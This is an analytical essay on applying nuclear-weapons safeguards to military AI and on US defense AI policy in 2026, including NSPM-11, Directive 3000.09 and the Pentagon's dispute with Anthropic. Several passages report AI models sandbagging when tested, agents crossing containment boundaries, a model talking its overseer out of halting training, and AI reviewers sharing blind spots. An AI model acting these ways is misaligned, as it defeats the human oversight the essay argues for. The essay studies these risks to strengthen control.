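Congress then required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and told the office to report on the effects of the cuts. As of May 2026 that report was overdue. By July 31 the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, including the one published in March.

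## What engineering analysis and experiments show about applying nuclear safeguards to AI

The Pentagon has no test procedure for frontier models, so a military that took charge of them would need other grounds for trusting them. Nuclear safeguards are the obvious candidate, but each depends on an assumption about the thing it protects. A coded lock works only if there is a single object that nobody can duplicate, and a limit of one in a million is meaningful only if everyone agrees which event to count.

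### Locks, files and chips

A stolen warhead still has its permissive action link (PAL), but a copied file of model weights does not include the developer's access controls. A password on the developer's service does not stop someone who runs the copy on other machines.

Developers can still guard the file of model weights, and the state can help them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined governments from stealing weights. The ideas behind a model are harder to protect. In a study that Hatz summarizes, Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that an AI project guarded as well as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas and that rival teams would stay close behind.

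Chips are a better place for a lock because they are physical objects. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to explore controls built into AI chips. Such a control might let a chip run a very large training job only after receiving a valid code, much as a warhead arms only after receiving one.

However, Ankit Panda's paper for the Federation of American Scientists warns against treating computing power like the material in a bomb. Only two isotopes are suitable for a bomb's core, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can say how much of each is significant. Nobody can name an equivalent amount of computing power, because a model's abilities also depend on its data and training methods. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive. Hatz's review adds that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. It also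 covers a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to one nuclear arms control has already handled, if governments develop the methods early and focus on chips.

### Limits on an event that nobody has defined

The 1968 safety criteria for warheads limit the chance of a nuclear detonation, an event that engineers can recognize. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse found that AI companies' safety frameworks often left their danger thresholds vague. xAI, for example, had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response.

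She suggests developing "limit evals", which test whether a model can do something catastrophic, such as guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. These would give a project a clear reason to stop. Unlike the warhead criteria, they would measure what a model can do rather than how often harm would result.

Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead. A single government project would have one advantage, because it could apply the same thresholds to everyone working on it. No domestic competitor would then gain by ignoring them, though foreign competitors still could.

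A numerical limit is easier to set when AI is one part of a system whose failure is clearly defined. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10 million per year. The idea comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by 1986 had set a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. The commission has explained its approach with the example of a skydiver. A rule can require that the parachute open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a cord or an automatic device should open it.

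Saltini and Pan prefer a limit of this kind to a promise that a human will stay "in the loop", because the promise does not say how safe the result has to be. To check a system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows one initial fault through every safeguard that might stop it. With invented figures, the calculation might run as follows:

- An AI system reports a missile attack that is not happening once a year.
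- Backup systems fail to correct the report 1 time in 1,000.
- Operators who check the original data miss the error 1 time in 100.
- Leaders act on the false warning 1 time in 10.

The product is 1 in a million per year, ten times the proposed limit. Designers would have to strengthen a safeguard or take the AI out of that role. But the multiplication is valid only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier failures have already happened. Operators who see only the AI's summary of the data will miss far more than 1 error in 100.

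Real figures would be hard to get. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI system on. The same shortage would make the system's error rate hard to estimate. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their methods handle human and organizational failings poorly. They write that governments might find they cannot calculate the risk with any confidence, but that the attempt would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

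### A system that can react to its safeguards

Nuclear surety assumes that the weapon has no aims of its own. A strong link functions the same whether or not an inspector is watching, so engineers can expect it to work in storage as it did in the laboratory. But AI agents have crossed the boundaries of tests meant to contain them. AI models are also becoming harder to oversee. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can tell tests from real use and might deliberately underperform when tested, which would make a good inspection result less reassuring.

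The nuclear rules that best fit AI are those written to guard against disloyal people. The Air Force's split-handling and split-knowledge procedures kept any one pair of people from getting everything needed for a launch. An AI project could likewise treat its model as a possibly disloyal insider and give it only part of a dangerous task or limited access to other systems. Splitting a task between two copies of one model would protect less than splitting it between two airmen, because if one copy has a harmful aim, the other probably does too.

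Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes keeping the officer who can halt a training run away from the model, so that the model cannot talk the officer out of halting it. Nuclear units have no such rule because warheads cannot influence their operators' decisions this way.

### People checking machines

The two-person rule works only if the second person can spot the first one's mistakes. When software recommends a target and a soldier approves it, the soldier is the second person. Soldiers might accept wrong advice because it came from a computer (automation bias) or reject good advice for the same reason (algorithm aversion).

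In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use AI advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it better.

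In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and the public did so 9 percent of the time. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

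This supports the view that military training helps, but it is weaker evidence about officers under fire, since the participants were students looking at drawings for a small amount of course credit. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The experiment could not measure what happens when the software fails to raise an alarm and nobody looks.

Both groups kept their original answer after correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion. This probably overstates the aversion. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

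Another result is relevant to the Pentagon's cuts to its testing office. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the cadets had only the label to judge by, and the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the label. If a department called a poorly tested model "tested", well-trained officers might trust it more.

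A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. It found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would endanger many civilians. Participants were less averse when the software explained its recommendation. One of the researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and that this claim risks becoming conventional wisdom. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people do not always give weight to an AI tool's output.

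People may behave differently in a study than in a war. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) doubted that people act normally under scrutiny. The commenter also noted that the Israeli study itself mentions reports of operators in Gaza approving targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on Lavender was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the danger came from the commanders' rules, which training individual operators would not correct.

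Distrust of an automated system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Explanations are not a complete remedy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review which found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much. It also cites an experiment in which teams that saw an AI's explanations sometimes deferred to it blindly. People catch fewer of a machine's errors when it is almost always right, so the human check may weaken as models improve, just when the remaining mistakes are hardest to see.

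### Machines checking machines

People cannot read everything an AI system produces, so a military project would probably use other models as reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1 dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1 time in 10,000. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss the same action about 1 time in 200 (0.5 × 0.01), or about 50 times as often. The same arithmetic applies to two strong links with a common cause of failure.

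Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. A supervisor comparing two reviewers' answers can spot a problem when they differ, but may mistake identical wrong answers for confirmation. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

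Buying models from several companies does not make their errors independent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models also made similar errors across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, so a person who checks the original evidence may add more to a review than another model would.

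Majority voting does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the majority did not always choose it. These studies tested models on exam questions and forecasts, so they do not show what share of dangerous actions two AI reviewers would both miss, but they do show that nobody should assume the reviewers are independent.

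### Reviews of the whole system

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country protects its nuclear systems against accidental or unauthorized use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls for new reviews that include AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but she thinks these assumptions may no longer hold. She also wants reviewers to look beyond the launch system, because AI used for intelligence analysis or targeting can shape what leaders believe during a crisis.

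Most nuclear-armed states that have spoken on the subject promise human control, but Su and colleagues find that these states have not defined which actions humans must control. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated system that reads every sensor and gives the president one confident recommendation. A human would technically still be in the loop, but would have no other information for judging the recommendation.

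Lin also argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. That depends on where the system got its data. Test data had reached NORAD's screens, but the satellites and radars showed no attack, so software connected directly to those sensors might have rejected the alarm. A reviewer would need access to classified designs to learn how the system was connected.

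Lin proposes sorting uses of AI by risk before any such review. A use is less risky if mistakes are minor, people have time to check the output, there is a clear right answer, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Predicting which part of a missile will wear out meets most of these conditions, while choosing targets in real time meets few. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable worried that tools would drift from less risky uses to riskier ones. The resulting report recommends new tests and approval before a tool is put to a riskier use. It also recommends testing the operators and the AI together, since a model that does well alone may still mislead the people who use it.

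### Is the nuclear comparison worth making?

Many critics think nuclear weapons are the wrong model for AI. It is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, it exists mainly as software, and private companies lead its development. Governments also lack the kind of shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Panda thinks AI might never have a comparable moment and could spread gradually, as electricity did.

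Hatz, who reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Past failures can also serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy partly because it seemed to preserve the US lead, and an AI plan that locked in one country's advantage might fail for the same reason. Even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

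Hatz says that comparing AI with nuclear weapons doesn't require the two to be closely similar. This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it does little to support the claim that military safeguards could replace civilian regulators. That claim does require close similarity, because the safeguards themselves would have to work on AI. Hatz's review also includes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. A military that trusted its borrowed safeguards too much could make the same mistake.

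### What carries over

Physical and computer security for weights carries over well, because it protects a place and a file whatever the model inside can do.

Staff screening also carries over to AI. Panda wants something like the Personnel Reliability Program for sensitive uses of AI and gives a new reason for it, which is that some people's behavior has changed after interacting with AI systems. Lin suggests that AI could help with the screening by flagging new information about a person for a human official to review. But screening only covers people inside the program, and a model sold to the public has millions of users whom nobody has vetted.

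The third safeguard that carries over is requiring a project to get approval from a separate authority. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian-led expert board that would vote before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model internally, and whenever the model gets access to more systems. The project's engineers would have to show that going ahead was safe, and approval would take more than a simple majority. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, but a longer pause would need more senior approval. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not be assessing their own work.

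She admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so a board that followed its rules would probably have to order pauses. The armed forces have successfully used separate approval for submarine hulls. But much of her design comes from civilian organizations, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for dissent and the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line.

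Coded locks and the practice of multiplying failure rates do not carry over to AI in their nuclear form. The locks fail when someone copies the weights, and the multiplication fails when reviewers share blind spots. A limit like the one for warheads cannot be set until someone defines the event it would count. Guards, screening and an approval board could protect a model that the military holds, but they would have no effect on a stolen copy or on a similar model that a company had already published.

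## What the policy record shows: how the US military governs its own AI

The Department of Defense already uses AI widely, so its directives and memoranda show whether it has adopted the nuclear safeguards that suit AI best: physical security, staff screening and approval by a separate authority. Written policy is good evidence of what leaders want and who may overrule whom, but weak evidence of what units do under pressure.

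### The autonomous weapons directive

The oldest of these rules is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not require a person to approve each shot, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

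Like the nuclear standards, the directive specifies an event to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its definition of an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Investigators can therefore recognize a failure after it happens. But the directive doesn't give designers a maximum probability of failure, such as the one-in-a-million limit for warheads.

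The department revised the directive in January 2023. An official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program. The update made clearer which weapons need an extra review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, another under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Nuclear surety groups also meet at these two stages. The Department of Energy takes part in their work, whereas the reviewers of autonomous weapons all belong to the department seeking the weapon. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

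Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, agreed that the revision had changed little. It accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The directive also largely excludes software that ranks possible targets for an officer, because the officer still makes the choice. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the rush to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over what an "autonomous weapon" is, and that the department should update its definitions rather than start again.

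### Principles and banned uses

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must be able to disengage or deactivate a governable system when it behaves in ways they did not intend. The 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with these principles. But the department did not set an inspection schedule for the principles or create a certification that a unit could lose.

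President Biden went further in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25. Its accompanying framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as removing the human from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An inspector can check compliance with a ban like this more easily than whether a level of judgment is "appropriate."

The Biden administration also sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for testing, although companies took part voluntarily. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, describes this arrangement and its replacement. Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Horowitz, who ran the experiment on AI advice, is a former Pentagon official.

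Biden's rules lasted about 19 months. Congress had not written them into law, so his successor could cancel them with a signature.

### January 2026: speed as policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in a January 9, 2026, memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the name the Department of Defense now uses. He described military AI as a race and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

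He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for the match between what a system does and what people want it to do, but in Pentagon offices it often means getting everyone to agree before acting. In the Pentagon sense, the sentence would be an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy, but in the researchers' sense it would be a decision to field systems whose behavior nobody fully trusts. An instruction to three million people about risk should specify which sense applies.

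In the strategy, Hegseth made the 30-day target for new models a "primary procurement criterion". The department's chief digital and AI officer must track projects by speed and impact and report every month. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, but none of errors or near misses. A project manager whose superiors rank projects by speed has a reason not to look hard for faults, much as Malmstrom's launch officers had a reason to cheat on their tests.

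He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. Directive 3000.09, the ethical principles and the manuals for testing AI are department policy rather than law, so the board's authority could extend to them, although the directive reserves its own waivers for the deputy secretary. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or to consult testers before granting them.

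The AI strategy reverses the burden of proof in nuclear surety, where a delay in approving the safety rules delays the weapon. Under the strategy, those who cause delays must justify them. For example, an office that refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI officer must justify its refusal within seven days.

Hegseth repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said barriers such as testing "are now treated as operational risks". He also redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. This definition omitted equity, one of the 2020 principles, and he did not mention the ability to switch off a misbehaving system.

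There is a reasonable case for much of this, since most of the three million people who are to receive AI tools will use them for office work, where mistakes mostly waste time. A new model may also be more accurate and harder to attack than the old one, so slow approval can leave people with the worse product. But the same strategy covers AI agents for "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it, and Hegseth set the same standard of speed for office work and targeting. Lin's proposal to sort uses by risk would have let the department move quickly on office tools while testing targeting systems.

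### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This conflicted with the department's existing agreement with Anthropic because of the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic was one of four frontier AI companies that signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the department in 2025, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

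*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that when Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, he maintained that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. Liang calls the measures against Anthropic "unprecedented". In May the Pentagon made agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The dispute with Anthropic went to federal court and was still open in October, though many other federal agencies continued to use Claude in some way.

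Nguyen separates two questions in the dispute: who controls a system once the military has it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. He thinks the real disagreement on the second question is whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He wants Congress to set them, which would answer Hegseth's objection to private companies making military policy and stop the executive from being the only judge of what "lawful" means.

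The designation could also affect what suppliers are willing to tell the department. Sandia's engineers spent years telling officials that older warheads were unsafe, and the government ignored them but did not cut off the laboratory. AI companies have now seen that a supplier can lose its federal business by objecting to a use. Anthropic was objecting to a policy, not reporting a defect, so the case does not show that the department would punish a company for reporting one. A cautious executive might still hesitate to do so.

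### NSPM-11 and its four requirements

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and so ended the list of banned uses. Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, terms the memorandum defines.

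| Requirement | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Nearest idea in nuclear surety |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The "always" in always/never |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions | The opposite of a weak link, which disables a weapon in a fire |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | None, because a warhead has no aims |
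| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed | Use control, in part |

Steerability is an advance on nuclear practice because it concerns the danger that a system will pursue the wrong goal. Robustness is more troublesome because a robust drone that loses contact with its operators over a city carries on, whereas a warhead designer would want it to become harmless. NSPM-11 does not define safety or require systems to fail safely, so engineers could meet its demands for reliability and robustness with a machine that consistently does something terrible. Only controllability would help then, and only if someone noticed in time.

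The memorandum addresses some of the gaps in testing. Trump gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard AI testing methods to his science adviser and the national cyber director. He also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress pays for it. Both reviewing officials are outside the armed services, so their review is a modest outside check on the methods, but it does not give them a say over any particular system.

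The Department of Energy, the second department responsible for nuclear surety, has a smaller role under the memorandum. It helps plan computing facilities and write a joint strategy on AI risk, but it does not certify AI systems and cannot withhold concurrence. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but does not require anyone to report incidents. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may contain some of the missing provisions. The four nuclear surety standards, by contrast, are public, though the vulnerabilities they guard against are secret.

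Security and staff screening have carried over better from nuclear weapons. Trump told the defense secretary and other officials to help willing companies protect their data centers, vet their staff and stop rivals from copying their models. These measures closely resemble guarded storage sites and the Personnel Reliability Program, except that companies can decline the help.

The June 2 order that set up voluntary reviews of new models gave the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, the job of deciding which models are advanced enough to qualify. Klare describes the reviews as a way to find and repair flaws. The order was partly a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which had proved very good at finding software weaknesses that hackers could exploit. This arrangement comes closer than anything else in the policy record to replacing civilian safeguards with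 military ones. Under Biden a civilian standards body tested commercial models, and now a military intelligence agency decides which ones qualify for review. The agency has the skills to judge a model's hacking abilities, but it also has an interest in the weaknesses such a model finds, because its own work includes breaking into foreign computers.

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. By early December, no new version appeared to have been publicly announced, so the 2023 rules still seemed to be in force. Horowitz thinks an update is sensible but that everything depends on its contents.

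### Who can switch the system off

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China* (Stan, 2026) calls this a ban on vendor "kill switches". Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

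A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a weapon locked until a code arrives, which protects against unauthorized use. Under NSPM-11, by contrast, the AI system is available from the start, and the rule removes the supplier's power to interrupt it, to protect against the system not working when a commander needs it.

The second danger is real. If a unit's software stopped during a battle because a company disapproved of the war or a hacker had found the company's off switch, the unit would be in the position General Lemnitzer feared for troops cut off from their codes.

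Nuclear practice partly supports the rule against letting an AI supplier turn off its system, since the laboratories that design warheads cannot turn them off in the field either. But the Department of Energy has a say before a crew handles a warhead. The Trump administration took away the AI supplier's ability to turn off its system and gave no separate body a similar say.

This leaves the power to stop the system with the people using it. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable, and controllability requires that somebody be able to take corrective action. But the memorandum does not specify whether that is the soldier next to the machine, a distant headquarters, or an office with no stake in the mission. PALs settled this question for nuclear weapons by requiring a code that the crew does not hold.

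The rule also affects repairs. A company may learn from its civilian customers, before the military does, that a certain phrase makes its model ignore instructions. It can fix its public service the same day, but it needs approval to make a material change to the military's copy. The approval requirement lets the department reject a bad update, but it can also leave a known flaw in place for weeks. Contracts could set a deadline for the department to accept or refuse an urgent fix.

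### A command for autonomous weapons

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to bring the military's drone operations together. He had already ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the top of the department, as *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July.

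According to an internal Pentagon memorandum of November 30, the team building the Autonomous Warfare Command plans to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command operating at a basic level by October 1. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. The command is also to have "service-like authorities", including some over buying equipment. A new command of this rank needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities" if Congress does not act.

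Putting one commander in charge can improve safety. The Air Force's Global Strike Command and Rickover's reactor program are precedents, though both also had strong technical rules and inspections. A command that buys drones, trains the crews and develops the tactics would also need to separate the people responsible for the schedule from those who set standards and audit the work, as SUBSAFE does. The November memorandum does not mention such a separation, but it is a single page about deadlines, so the omission is weak evidence. The command's charter will be better evidence, particularly whether it gives anyone the power to ground a drone that the commander wants to fly.

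### Responsible speed or lost oversight

Nguyen views this record favorably. He thinks NSPM-11 requires speed and safeguards together, and says the government depends on technology it did not build and is using contracts, tests and competition among suppliers to make that technology trustworthy. Klare also sees the administration becoming more cautious after its hands-off policy of 2025, partly because advanced models had got around limits set by their programmers. Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He agrees that humans in a clear chain of command should be accountable for how the military uses AI, as experts from both parties have long argued.

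Critics see oversight disappearing under pressure from a rival. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's passages on constitutional rights as "lip service". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from governance first to adoption first. The January strategy and NSPM-11 support the critics on rivalry, since both justify haste by what competitors are doing.

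The two sides differ mainly over whether accountability afterward can replace permission beforehand. Commanders who know they will answer for an unlawful strike have a reason to be careful, and that may be enough for most military software, since people can find and correct mistakes. Nuclear surety does not rely on this, because punishing someone after a detonation would be pointless. An AI system that could help make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control should require permission beforehand, as nuclear weapons do. NSPM-11 applies the same accountability rule to these systems as to mail-sorting software.

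Even for ordinary uses, accountability depends on someone enforcing it. Horowitz doubts that many people trust this White House to do so, and says it has spent 18 months showing that it believes executive power has no limits. The text of the June memorandum supports the favorable reading, but the critics describe more accurately who holds power. A board can waive the department's own test rules, its independent testing office has lost most of its staff, and a supplier that insists on limits can lose its contracts.

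### What Congress may change

Members of both parties have tried to put some of these rules into law. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, with a framework for autonomous weapons that Liang sets out in detail. The bill largely follows a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would:

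- require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- put the senior review from Directive 3000.09 into law;
- create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses;
- ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

If the senior review were required by statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The repository would address the problem that kept Sandia's engineers from learning about accidents with their own weapons, but only if the engineers who need the reports can read them. The nuclear ban does not cover using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

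The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and supported a joint command for robotics. It also gave DOT&E the job of testing autonomous weapons against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The legal duty to test will achieve little if the office doesn't have enough testers.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. An early text from the House Armed Services Committee has one section on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and another on deploying models rapidly. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of this becomes law. Meanwhile, lawmakers and the Pentagon have been quarreling in public,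 as Field (2026) observes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

Gillibrand and the Republican Jim Banks have also introduced a bill on AI companies with Pentagon contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and other important problems within seven days. These deadlines resemble the nuclear rule that a military service must report a failed inspection within 24 hours.

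All these reports would go to the Pentagon, however. They would help it watch its suppliers but give outsiders no better view of the Pentagon, and a company would have to disclose any worrying fault to its largest customer. Sending copies to another agency, or to the congressional armed services committees, would make the reports harder for the department to ignore.

### Britain and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules on "dependable" AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936. Like the American directives, they come from the department that uses the technology, so they are not civilian oversight. They require parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, whereas Hegseth's January strategy told each service chief and combatant commander to appoint an "AI Integration Lead" to work AI into the way the force fights.

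Much less is public about the rules inside China's armed forces. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two leaders set up no way to verify this. NSPM-11 asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without naming China or offering evidence. The claim may be true, but American officials cannot easily check it. Chinese officials can read all of the memorandum except its classified annex. Within three weeks of the signing, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reported that Trump had instructed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.
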